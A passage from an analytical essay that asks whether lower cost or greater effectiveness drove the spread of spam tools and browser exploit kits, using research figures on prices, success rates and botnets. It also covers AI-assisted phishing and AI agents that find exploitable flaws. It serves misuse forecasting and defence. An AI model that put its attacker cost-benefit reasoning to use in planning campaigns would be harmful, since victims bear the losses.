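# Does lower cost or greater effectiveness better predict the spread of malicious tools?

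## What cost and effectiveness mean to an attacker

Malicious tools are programs and services that people use to commit crimes or abuse others. Some send spam, while others knock websites offline for a fee, break into computers through the web browser, or paste one person's face onto another's body. Many are used only by the small group of skilled people who wrote them, but a few reach thousands of users who could not have written such tools themselves.

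A tool can spread because it has become cheaper to use or more effective. Six families of tools are documented well enough to compare: spam tools, browser exploit kits (packages of code that take over a visitor's machine through software flaws), DDoS-for-hire services (which overload a website with traffic on a customer's behalf), ransomware-as-a-service (rented software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), face-swap apps, and AI chatbots and agents. For each family, the question is whether the tools first became cheaper to use or more effective.

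Whether cost or effectiveness better predicts the spread of malicious tools matters for forecasting the misuse of AI. Developers usually judge the danger of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, by testing what it can do. If earlier tools spread when they became cheap, such tests would understate the danger of a model that has no new abilities but makes existing ones very cheap to use. If earlier tools spread when they began to work, a falling price matters little until the model reaches some level of competence.

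Existing forecasts do not settle whether lower cost or greater effectiveness better predicts spread. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. None of these four factors was the main driver across the nine models. This is weak evidence, since a language model simulating security experts supplied most of the estimates, and the researchers advise against relying on the exact numbers. They also note that the factors are not independent, since a higher chance of success may attract more attackers.

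Mass adoption here means use by many separate actors. There is no complete count of criminals, so the evidence may be a count of users, a share of all attacks or a volume of traffic, and each history has to state which. One measure can rise without another, as when one busy spammer doubles the world's spam while the number of spammers stays the same.

### The attacker's sum

An attacker who wants money faces much the same sum as any small business:

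profit = *n*(*pv* − *c*) − *F*

An attacker makes *n* attempts. Each attempt costs *c* whether or not it succeeds, has a probability *p* of succeeding, and brings in *v* if it does. *F* is the upfront cost of whatever the attacker must buy or learn before the first attempt. Effectiveness is *pv*, the average yield of an attempt. Cost covers both *c* and *F*, and includes money, time, skill and exposure to arrest. Price refers only to the money.

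Measuring hours and prison risk in dollars is a simplification. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula and treats time and money as exchangeable, though it acknowledges that the exchange is imperfect. Economists of crime have made comparable simplifications since Gary Becker's 1968 work. In Hui and Zhou's version, from *The Economics of Hacking* (2020), a person commits a cybercrime when its expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, exceeds what that person could gain legally. Forgone wages and the risk of arrest therefore both weigh against the crime. Hui and Zhou cite a 2017 finding that international police cooperation cut DDoS attacks by at least 11.8 percent, which is some evidence that attackers respond to the risk of arrest.

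Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that attacking ordinary internet users is worthwhile only if the average gain, counting failures as well as successes, exceeds the cost. That cost includes finding the victims and turning access into cash. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", and argues that if online crime cost next to nothing, as many people assume, criminals would attack every target all the time and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

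An attack can work and still not be worth running. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. An attacker who knew the name could get into that account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker would make from the accounts that used them as passwords.

An attacker's cost per success is the cost of an attempt, *c*, divided by its probability of success, *p*. It is easy to confuse with the cost of the one attempt that worked, which leaves out the failures. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000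 and also produced several dozen lesser findings. The paper says the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for the AI company Anthropic, measured every term of the sum except the upfront cost. In a simulation, they ran an AI agent on 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Each run cost $1.22 on average. Two runs found a flaw the agent could exploit, so each success cost $1,738 and took in an average of $1,847, for a profit of $109. A modest fall in cost or rise in takings would roughly double or triple that profit, and a modest change in the other direction would wipe it out.

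### The same ratio, different profits

Suppose an attacker spends $500 on software and a mailing list, then sends 100,000 fraudulent messages at half a cent each. One message in 10,000 succeeds (*p* = 0.0001), and each success brings in $100. The attacker takes $1,000 from ten victims and spends $1,000 in total, so the attack breaks even. Doubling the chance of success would produce a profit of $1,000, while halving every cost would produce a profit of $500.

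| | Attempts | Revenue | Total cost | Profit | Revenue ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 1 |
| Chance of success doubles | 100,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 2 |
| All costs halve | 100,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | 2 |
| All costs halve, attacker still spends $1,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 3 |

Either change doubles the ratio of revenue to cost. A profit-seeker who enters any trade that returns at least $1.50 on the dollar would enter this one after either change, so the two are interchangeable for that person. Cost per success also falls from $50 to $25 in both cases. But profit is $1,000 in one case and $500 in the other, which matters to anyone who needs a campaign to earn a minimum amount.

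The last row reverses the order. An attacker who keeps spending $1,000 after the price cut can send three times as many messages and ends up $2,000 ahead, provided the extra recipients are as gullible as the original ones. The value of a price cut therefore depends on the bottleneck, which is whatever limits how many attacks an actor can complete. Cheaper attempts are worth more than better ones when money is the bottleneck, but an attacker limited by the supply of victims can't use the savings to carry out more attacks.

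Someone with only $600 cannot fund the full campaign upfront after the rise in effectiveness, because it still costs $1,000. After paying the initial $500, they could send 20,000 messages, which would bring in about $400 and leave them about $200 short. After the price cut, the full campaign costs $500, so they can run it. The rise in effectiveness could still be enough if the first victims pay within days, because the $400 can fund another 80,000 messages and the campaign then ends in profit. A small budget therefore shuts people out mainly when they must pay the tool's seller long before their victims pay them.

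Attackers differ in more than their savings. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), types of attacker differ in ability, development cost and the expected cost of being identified, and each type attacks only if its gains exceed its costs. A defence that lowers the yield of existing routes can then only shrink the set of active attackers. This result is a theorem about a model and isn't based on data, but the model is a useful way to picture mass adoption. A change in cost or effectiveness makes attacking worthwhile for some number of people, and that number depends on how many were close to breaking even.

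### How far each can move

A cost cut can save no more than the attacker now spends. In the example, free software and free messages would add only $1,000 to the profit of a campaign of that size. Effectiveness also has a limit, since *p* cannot exceed 1, but a campaign in which one message in 10,000 succeeds is far below that limit. Raising *p* tenfold would add $9,000 to profit, whereas dividing all costs by ten would add $900.

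Very cheap attempts are hard to stop because they can stay profitable even when nearly all of them fail. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack becomes unprofitable once the chance of blocking it exceeds 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *v* is the value of a success. At half a cent a message and $100 a victim, that threshold is 99.995 percent. In the example, 99.99 percent of messages fail, which is just below the threshold, so once the attacker has paid the upfront cost, each further message is still worth sending.

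When attempts are expensive and already succeed often, attackers have more room to cut costs than to raise the success rate. One example is spear phishing, which uses fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment with 101 participants in which 54.2 percent of those who received emails from human experts clicked the link, as did 53.8 percent of those who received emails from an AI system. The click rates were nearly equal, but an expert needed 30 minutes per email and the AI system an estimated one minute. Assuming average US wages and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to money, an hour of expert phishing would lose about $31, while an hour with the AI system would make about $66.

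On the study's figures, better emails alone would not have made the human expert's work profitable. Even if every recipient had clicked, each email would have brought in about $3.20 on average, against more than $17 of the expert's time. To make a profit, the expert would have had to spend less time on each email or earn more from each click. The dollar figures are uncertain because the payoff of $136 per victim comes from industry estimates, the 2.35 percent conversion rate comes from legitimate marketing, and the study leaves out the time a criminal spends after the click. The comparison is more reliable than the amounts because the same assumptions apply to both sides.

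The click is also only one step in the attack. A thief who steals a bank password still has to get the money out, and Herley reports that the limiting factor is recruiting money mules, people who pass on stolen funds in a way the bank cannot reverse. A program that steals twice as many passwords earns the thief nothing more if the mules are already fully occupied. The *p* in the sum is the chance of completing every step, so a high success rate at one step is weak evidence of a high *p*.

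Upfront cost is different again, because the more attempts an attacker makes, the less it adds to the cost of each one. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that take fresh effort for each victim. Automation moves an attack from the second group towards the first, often by raising *F* to lower *c*. The spear-phishing researchers estimated that their system took 260 hours to build, or $16,120 of an engineer's time. Assuming Russian wages and the middle assumption about clicks, a phisher would need 10,213 targets before building the system paid better than an ordinary job.

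Costs of this kind appear to hold real attackers back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict that large fixed costs make mass attackers slow to adopt new exploits, likely to use only one flaw per version of a program, and inclined to prefer flaws that are simple to attack. They found all three patterns in records of two million attack signatures, which means that most attackers waited a while before using a better exploit that was already available.

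### Attackers who are not after money

For some attackers, *v* is not a sum of money. Carlini and Nasr's group list curiosity, ideology, disruption and espionage among the reasons people have attacked computers. In a 2002 survey of more than 200 hackers that Hui and Zhou cite, only 4 percent named money as their main motive, while 36 percent said they wanted to advance the technology and 34 percent to solve puzzles. The survey predates most of the criminal markets discussed here, and hackers who talk to researchers may be less malicious than those who don't. Still, a theory based only on profit would leave out many attackers, especially harassers.

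Such people can use the same sum with their own satisfaction as *v*, but they have no takings to reinvest, so they can spend only what they already have. They also skip the hardest step. Herley notes that an attacker who wants only acknowledgement is finished once he has the screenshots or the defaced web page. A schoolboy who wants to humiliate one classmate needs a single success. It hardly matters to him whether the tool fails one time in ten or one in a hundred, so long as the result is convincing enough to hurt, but whether he uses it probably depends on whether it takes a week to learn or two minutes.

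Cost does not always matter most to attackers who aren't seeking profit. A spy with one target and a large budget cares a lot about *p* and very little about *c*. The spear-phishing study favours full automation except in single disruptive attacks, such as the 2016 email that caught John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In such attacks, the extra minutes a person spends polishing the email matter little. But spies are few, so if a tool reaches thousands of people who want no money from it, most of them are likely to resemble the schoolboy.

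### What counts as which

Many changes to a tool could be classed as either lower cost or greater effectiveness, so both terms must be defined before the evidence is examined. A change lowers cost if it reduces the money, time, skill or risk of arrest that an attack involves. It raises effectiveness if a larger share of attempts succeeds or if each success yields more. If a change does both, the two effects are counted separately, each with its own size and date.

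Ready-made packaging counts as a cost cut under this rule. Allodi, who spent years observing a Russian market for attack tools, describes in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) how skilled sellers took over the engineering and so made attacks much easier for buyers. Buyers needed less skill, but the packaged exploit worked no better than it had for its author.

Counting packaging as a reduction in cost tilts the comparison towards cost, and packaging is so common in the history of these tools that this rule can decide the answer. The objection to the rule has some force, because a beginner who could not write an exploit had a success rate of zero before the package and a respectable one after it, which looks like greater effectiveness to the beginner. But the beginner could already have reached the same success rate through months of study or by hiring an expert, and the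 package reduced the time or money required. Readers who are not persuaded can count packaging as effectiveness instead and see which conclusions still hold.

A definition of cost can also include effectiveness. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a collapse in the cost of attacks, and it lists success rate and time to completion among the measures that would reveal one. This is reasonable, since a tool that fails less often wastes less effort. But if a higher success rate counts as a lower cost, nearly every improvement is a cost reduction, and the claim that cost matters most becomes true by definition. Cost per success can't separate the two either, because it falls both when attempts cost less and when more of them succeed.

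Better targeting is hard to classify as lower cost or greater effectiveness. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calculates that if 1 percent of people can be made to pay, attacking everybody breaks even only when the net gain from a success is 99 times the cost of an attempt. An absurd opening story drives away all but the most gullible, so the scammer spends hours of correspondence only on likely payers. The scammer may think of this as saving time, but under the rule it counts as effectiveness because a larger share of conversations end in payment.

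Progress in computing makes cost and effectiveness especially hard to separate, because the same improvement can be described as a gain in either. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguishes an access effect, by which more people can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which the same resources achieve more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies this distinction to the cost of training AI. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and the same advances let anyone who still had $1,000 to spend train a better one. For a malicious tool, an improvement counts as lower cost if its users paid less for the old result, and as greater effectiveness if they paid the old price for a better one. When a task has a ceiling,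 as handwriting recognition does, further progress mostly widens access.

### Preceding, predicting and causing

A change in a tool's cost or effectiveness precedes mass adoption if it happens first. It predicts adoption if knowing about such changes, but not what followed, would have improved forecasts across many tools. It causes adoption if fewer people would have taken up the tool without it. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

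A price cut that comes before mass adoption did not necessarily cause it. A third event, such as a new way for victims to pay, may bring in both cheaper tools and more users, with the cheaper tools arriving first. Sellers may cut prices to capture demand they already expect. Early growth in a tool's use may also lower its price, so the cut may be partly a result of adoption already under way. In Allodi's market data, more expensive exploits were less likely to appear in mass attacks, but Allodi says only that attackers' economics are "correlated" with the risk, which does not establish that price caused the difference.

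Finding out what predicts spread also requires examples of tools that failed to spread, and the six histories contain mainly tools that succeeded. For every cheap tool that spread, there may have been twenty equally cheap ones that didn't, and those left little trace. Criminals advertise their prices, but as Murray and colleagues observe, what little they disclose about their attacks usually concerns the successful ones, which makes a true success rate very hard to compute. A fall in price is therefore much easier to date than a rise in effectiveness, and in some cases price may seem to have changed first only because nobody was measuring effectiveness.

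## Bulk email software and spam services

Before email, advertising to a million strangers meant paying for printing and postage. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, or at least $250,000 for a million. About 2.15 percent of recipients responded, so the cheapest mailings cost roughly $12 per response. Email removed nearly all of that expense, and bulk email advertising began soon after email itself.

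Finn Brunton's *Spam*, a history of the trade, ends the pre-commercial period in 1995. Over the next eight years, senders promoted shares they planned to dump and ran "Nigerian prince" frauds. Many used ready-made mailing programs and address lists, and a spammer of that time might handle everything from mailing to customer service, according to *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011). Reliable prices for those early programs are scarce because spammers rarely discussed their finances. The best-known sales figure comes from a 2003 newspaper investigation of Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", who reportedly made 360 sales of a herbal stimulant per million messages.

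After 2003, new laws and better filters made this method harder to use. Mail providers began sharing blacklists of the machines that sent spam, and spammers responded by sending through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A botnet spreads the mail over thousands of machines, so blocking any one of them stops little of the spam. Some botnet owners then rented their networks to other spammers.

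Cutwail, which appeared in 2007, was one of the largest spam services. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes its business using 16 of its servers, obtained from hosting companies. Customers logged in to a website in Russian or English, wrote a message and chose a list of addresses. They had an instruction manual and a support team, and could usually get a free trial. All of this lowered cost because customers needed less skill. Cutwail also raised effectiveness by running each draft through a popular spam filter, so that the customer could reword it until it passed.

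Volume is the best measure of spam's adoption. One industry estimate for 2008 was 120 billion messages a day. By 2010 spam made up 89 percent of all email, and botnets sent 88 percent of it. This enormous output came from a fairly small trade. Spamdot.biz, a private forum for leading spammers, had 1,929 registered users, and Stone-Gross and colleagues could identify only nine Cutwail customers on the servers they examined. When the authorities or security firms took down one big spammer in 2009, worldwide email traffic fell by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

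### What a million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues measured the success rate of spam by joining a botnet called Storm. Storm divided its machines into workers, which sent the spam, and proxies, which relayed orders from a few master servers. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the orders so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The experiment added no spam, because Storm would have sent the messages anyway. The copy worked like the real shop until a visitor clicked "Checkout", when it showed an error page. The study therefore counted attempts to buy as sales, though some of those buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards refused.

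Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the workers received orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. These brought 10,522 visits and 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or about 30 visits, 0.08 sales and $7.86 of revenue per million messages. Spammers usually worked as affiliates, independent advertisers who earn a commission from the shop. At the typical commission of 40 to 50 percent, they would have kept between $3.14 and $3.93 per million messages.

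Paying someone else to deliver a million messages cost just under $80 at the time, or about $2.60 per visit. Compared with advertisements sent by post, the emails drew about 700 times fewer responses per recipient but cost at least 3,000 times less to send. A click is a weaker sign of interest than a reply to a letter, so this comparison overstates spam's relative effectiveness. Spam spread even though it was far less effective per attempt than the postal advertising it imitated, which is hard to explain except by its low cost.

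The pharmacy campaign would have lost money if delivery had cost $80 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues calculated that delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to be profitable, and concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. The same addresses appeared in that campaign and in the emails Storm used to infect new machines, which only its owners would have sent.

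Cutwail's 2010 prices support the same conclusion. A customer could pay $100 to $500 per million messages, or $10,000 a month for a botnet able to send 100 million a day, which works out to $3.33 per million at full use. By 2012 the marginal price was $20 to $50 per million, according to the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*. Storm's campaign made 0.08 sales per million messages. The table shows how many a pharmacy spammer would have needed to cover each price, assuming a 40 percent commission on an average order of $98.

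| Year | Offer | Price per million messages | Sales needed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Delivery by a third party | just under $80 | 2 |
| 2010 | Cutwail, paid by the message | $100–$500 | 2.6–13 |
| 2010 | Cutwail, rented by the month and fully used | $3.33 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | Marginal price of delivery | $20–$50 | 0.5–1.3 |

Only the monthly rental comes close to breaking even, and that excludes the cost of addresses, which sold for $25 to $50 per million. Customers who paid by the message must have earned much more from each success than a pharmacy affiliate did, or else lost money. Phishing, which steals passwords and account details, was the most common use of the Cutwail servers, and a stolen bank account can be worth far more than a $39 commission. The amount customers earned from each success therefore helped determine whether they could afford to rent.

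The prices also show no steady fall that could explain the spread of spam. They are not strictly comparable, since a one-off job and a month's rental are different products, but they all date from after spam had reached a huge volume. The large drop in cost came earlier, with the move from paper to email. Botnets kept the cost of sending low after providers began blocking the older methods.

This analysis depends heavily on one campaign with 28 sales, few enough that chance could have moved the total by a third. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rate elsewhere. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. At 120 billion messages a day, that is about $4.60 per million messages. The volume figure is four years older than the revenue figure, so the comparison is rough,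 but the result is close enough to $7.86 to suggest that Storm's campaign was not an outlier.

### Whether filters shrank the trade

If the spread of spam depended mainly on its effectiveness, the trade should have shrunk as filters improved. By 2008 the filters were very good. Mail servers accepted only about 24 percent of Storm's pharmacy messages. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let fewer than 7 in 100,000 into the inbox, Yahoo fewer than 2 and Hotmail none. These results come from one campaign over a few weeks. Carmack's reported success rate was more than 4,000 times higher than Storm's. The two sold different products and Carmack's figure is anecdotal, but a gap that large probably reflects a real decline in effectiveness.

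Spam volume still grew. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* contrasts Bill Gates's January 2004 prediction that spam would be solved within two years with a December 2006 *New York Times* headline reporting that spam had doubled.

It is harder to show that filters caused the growth. Kanich and colleagues say that filters "forced" spammers to send more, but a lower success rate alone is not a reason to send more, and a spammer whose messages no longer cover their cost should stop. Filters can raise volume if a second attempt might succeed. Storm's software varied the wording of every message slightly, so a new version could get past a filter that had caught the last one. When a message costs a small fraction of a cent, it may be worth trying the same person many times.

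*The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which making messages more expensive always reduces the total amount of spam. Better filters protect the people who install them, but may increase both the total amount of spam and the amount received by people who keep their old filters. This result is theoretical, and the growth of email would have raised the volume of spam in any case. Still, the result fits what happened better than the idea that spam depends mainly on getting past filters.

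Prices show that spammers cared about filters. Addresses at free email services such as Gmail and Yahoo sold for about half as much as others, probably because those services filtered mail better. Hijacked machines not yet on a blacklist sold at a premium. About 75 percent of Cutwail's machines were on a blacklist within six hours of coming online, but spammers could replace them cheaply. A thousand newly infected computers cost about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that Cutwail's operators paid between $1,500 and $15,000 on a recurring basis to maintain a network with about 121,000 machines online each day.

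Filters may still have reduced the number of spammers. Kanich and colleagues suspected that a campaign like Storm's could be profitable only for a group that wrote its own software and ran its own botnet, which would exclude most beginners. Rented botnets and affiliate programmes had the opposite effect because they let less skilled people join. Without a count of spammers over time, nobody can say which effect was larger. The survival of spam despite its falling success rate is therefore stronger evidence about volume than about how many people took part.

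### Why scammers write unbelievable emails

Sending more messages helps only if the later steps also take little time and money. In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays money in the hope of receiving a fortune later, and the scammer has to correspond with each person who replies, sometimes for a long time. The emails seem designed to be unconvincing. In one online collection, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries, although the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria".

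Herley's explanation for absurd scam stories is that they screen out people who would never pay. The scammer loses the most on people who believe the story for weeks and then back out. Suppose a believable story brings 1,000 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay $2,000 each. If each correspondence costs the scammer $100 in time, the scammer takes in $20,000 but spends $100,000, a loss of $80,000. An absurd story might bring only 50 replies, 8 of them from people who will pay. The scammer then takes in $16,000 and spends $5,000, making a profit of $11,000 from fewer victims.

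When victims are rare, an attacker has to be much more selective to avoid wasting effort. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker is fairly good at guessing who will pay. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the attacker profits most by catching 8.2 percent of the population. If one in a hundred is, that figure drops to 0.34 percent. The number of people caught therefore falls about 24-fold when victims become ten times rarer.

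Herley offers a model but no data on which emails make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* proposes the simpler explanation that newcomers with little money copy a familiar format because it is cheap, and that most of them may fail. A few scammers with better stories could be earning more. Counting emails cannot settle which explanation is right, because common emails are not necessarily profitable.

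On either account, scammers spend much less on the first message than on corresponding with the people who reply. If Herley is right, low cost explains why scammers write to everybody, but their profit depends on how many of the people who reply go on to pay. If software such as AI chatbots could handle the correspondence, scammers would have less reason to discourage doubtful readers from replying.

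### Cutting off the payments

Spammers who sold goods were limited instead by the need for a bank that would accept their customers' card payments. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, software and imitation luxury goods. They traced the payments for 76 of the orders to only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

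Banks were also much harder to replace than anything else in the business. A spammer could register a new web domain for under $1 and rent a server for as little as $30 a month. Opening a merchant account took days or weeks, and banks held back part of a risky merchant's takings as security, which the merchant could lose if the account closed. Three large pharmacy programmes processed more than $170 million in orders over four years, according to Krebs on Security (2012). But one programme's profit was only 16.3 percent of revenue, according to slides by Savage (2013), who worked on both the Storm and the banking studies.

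Software and drug companies soon began to target payments to spam-advertised shops. An investigator would buy something from a shop, find out which bank took the money and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes over two years, made 429 successful purchases and combined the results with records of about 170 complaints. Nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. Sellers who lost an account after a complaint carried on at the same bank in only about one case in ten, compared with more than a third of cases when there had been no complaint.

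The trade in counterfeit software collapsed after one large software company began, in November 2011, to complain about every programme and pursue each new account its sellers opened. Many programmes closed, and one participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the business. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping that company's products, but they continued to sell counterfeits of other brands.

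Pharmacies suffered less because the complaints against them were less thorough and they had more money to adapt. Some changed banks, and others hid what they were selling or replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. Several tried to screen out investigators by asking new customers for identity documents, which also deterred real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were still going through.

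Losing a bank raised a seller's costs, since the seller had to forfeit money and find another bank. It also reduced effectiveness, because customers could no longer pay. Spammers could respond to a filter by sending more messages, but extra messages were useless if no bank would take the buyers' money. A fall in effectiveness could therefore destroy a spam business if cheap sending could not make up for it.

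McCoy and colleagues measured purchases and bank accounts, so their results do not show how much less spam people received. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) uses figures from the security company Kaspersky Lab to describe signs of a fall in spam in 2012, after years in which it made up 80 to 90 percent of email. The timing fits both the campaign against payments and the earlier takedowns of botnets, and some advertisers may have moved from email to other places online.

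## Browser exploit kits

The botnets that sent most of the world's spam needed a steady supply of hijacked computers, and browser exploit kits became one of the main ways to get them. A kit runs on a web server and holds several exploits, each for a different software flaw. It uses these exploits against people whose browsers load a page from the server.

A victim typically opens an ordinary website that has been hacked or is showing a malicious advertisement, and the page silently redirects the browser to the kit's server. The kit checks the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins (Flash and Java were common targets) and sends a matching exploit. If the exploit works, the machine downloads and runs whatever program the kit's customer has chosen, such as one that steals bank passwords. The victim doesn't have to click on anything and may never notice.

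*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012) describes how this arrangement let criminals specialise. The kit's author dealt with browser flaws, while customers supplied the malware and found the visitors. Customers could also buy visitors. One service paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the visitors to a kit called Blackhole.

In the attacker's calculation, the kit's price is an upfront cost, each visit is an attempt, and the infection rate is the chance that an attempt gets past its first step.

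### Higher prices, less work

The first kits made attacks easier to carry out without making them more powerful. WebAttacker, which Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* identifies as the earliest, appeared in 2006. It sold for $15 and contained exploits for seven known flaws, according to eWeek's *How Attack Toolkits Impact the Cyber-Underground*. A skilled attacker could have used the same flaws without the kit, so the buyer mainly saved time and effort.

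Three Russian programmers began testing MPack in June 2006. The Register's *MPack developer on automated infection kit* (2007) puts its price at $700 to $1,000, including a year of support, and reports that people blamed it for hundreds of thousands of infections within a year. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes MPack's infection rate of about 50 percent as a claim.

MPack later became much cheaper, but other kits became more expensive as the trade grew. A single-domain Phoenix licence cost $400 in November 2009, and by 2012 the price started at $2,200. Buyers apparently valued the skill and time the kit saved them more than the extra money. If price had been the main barrier to buying kits, a more than fivefold increase should have held Phoenix back.

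Blackhole, which appeared in September 2010, reduced the work further. Softpedia (2011) lists a year's licence at $1,500, three months at $700, and rental of a ready-made server at $50 a day or $500 for four weeks. The rental included updates to the exploits as well as web domains, which had to be replaced often. Grier and colleagues found that domains hosting exploits stayed in use for a median of only 2.5 hours.

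Renting Blackhole lowered the upfront cost but made a full year's use more expensive. A newcomer could try it for $50, but renting the server for a year at the four-week rate cost $6,500, more than four times the $1,500 price of the annual licence. Customers who rented paid extra to avoid running a server themselves and buying a year's licence before they had infected anyone.

In May 2011 someone leaked a copy of Blackhole, which anyone could then download for free. Its author, known as Paunch, still had more than 1,000 paying customers and was making $50,000 a month when Russian police arrested him in October 2013, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2013). The leaked copy came without hosting or new exploits, so customers were probably paying for those. Hosting saved them work, and new exploits kept the infection rate from falling. Dunham and Hartman, in *Blackhole exploit kit dominates the market*,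 attribute the kit's dominance to both the "right price point" and continued development.

### Paying more for better exploits

Paunch also sold a more effective kit, Cool, for $10,000 a month, about 20 times the price of renting Blackhole. Cool contained exploits that other criminals did not have, and an associate announced a budget of $100,000 to buy more. In January 2013, KrebsOnSecurity reported that only two gangs were using it. New exploits in Cool tended to appear in Blackhole soon after researchers publicly identified them, so Blackhole's customers got some of the best exploits late but at a much lower price.

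Cool was worth its higher price only if a customer earned enough from each extra infected machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer had 100,000 visitors a month, and that Blackhole infected 10 percent of them and Cool 20 percent. Cool would then bring 10,000 extra infections for an extra $9,500, so each would have to be worth at least 95 cents. The Cutwail study reported that infected machines sold for about 1 to 13 cents each, so a customer who resold them at those prices would have lost heavily by switching to Cool.

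A gang that used the machines for extortion could earn much more. SecurityWeek reports figures from the technology company Cisco for a later kit, Angler: 62 percent of infections delivered ransomware, 2.9 percent of those victims paid, and the average ransom was $300. That works out to about $5.40 per infected machine. On those figures, Cool would have been a bargain for an extortionist, and one of its two users was a ransomware gang. The high price may not have been the only reason Cool had so few users, since Paunch may have limited sales to keep the exploits secret for longer.

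Angler was the most successful kit of the mid-2010s, and it was also unusually effective. Menn (2015), in *Cisco security researchers disable big distributor of 'ransomware'*, reports that analysts at several companies considered it the best kit at taking over computers, with an infection rate of up to 40 percent. But Cisco's security research group, Talos, attributed up to half of Angler's activity to a single operation, which Cisco estimated infected about 529,000 machines a month.

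Blackhole and Angler both led the market, but Blackhole did so with many customers and a modest price, despite what the available figures suggest was a much lower infection rate. Angler's volume depended heavily on one big operator, who had more to gain from a high infection rate than a beginner with few visitors. Two kits are too few to establish a rule, but cheap access seems to have mattered more for the number of users and effectiveness more for the number of victims.

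### How often the kits worked

In the spring of 2012, Grier and colleagues examined about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had identified. They attributed 29 percent to Blackhole. Its share of the kit market was probably larger, because nearly half of the sites delivered a malicious program directly, with no sign of whether a kit was involved. Blackhole accounted for 55 percent of the domains that the researchers could link to a kit.

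A kit's share of malicious sites does not show how many criminals used it. Incognito, the second most common kit, was behind 13 percent of the domains hosting attacks, but 92 percent of the domains leading to it delivered the same password-stealing program, so it may have had only a few customers. Blackhole delivered the widest range of malware, which is better evidence that many separate criminals used it. Some of them may have used the free leaked copy.

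Blackhole was the leading exploit kit, yet screenshots of its control panels showed that it infected only 9 to 14 percent of visitors. Kits typically advertised 15 to 25 percent, according to Allodi, Kotov and Massacci in *MalwareLab*. The screenshots are anecdotal, and the true rates could be lower because kit developers had a reason to make their statistics look good.

Allodi and colleagues tested infection rates independently. They collected 34 kits that had leaked from criminal markets and ran ten of them, released between 2007 and 2011, against virtual computers in an isolated laboratory. They replaced the real malware with a harmless program that reported back whenever it ran.

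The first experiment failed, but its results help explain what an infection rate measures. The researchers had expected each exploit to succeed on some attempts and fail on others, depending on what else was in the browser's memory. Instead, each exploit worked every time or never. If that holds outside the laboratory, a 10 percent infection rate mostly means that one visitor in ten has software the kit can attack. The rate should then fall as people update their software, even if the kit doesn't change.

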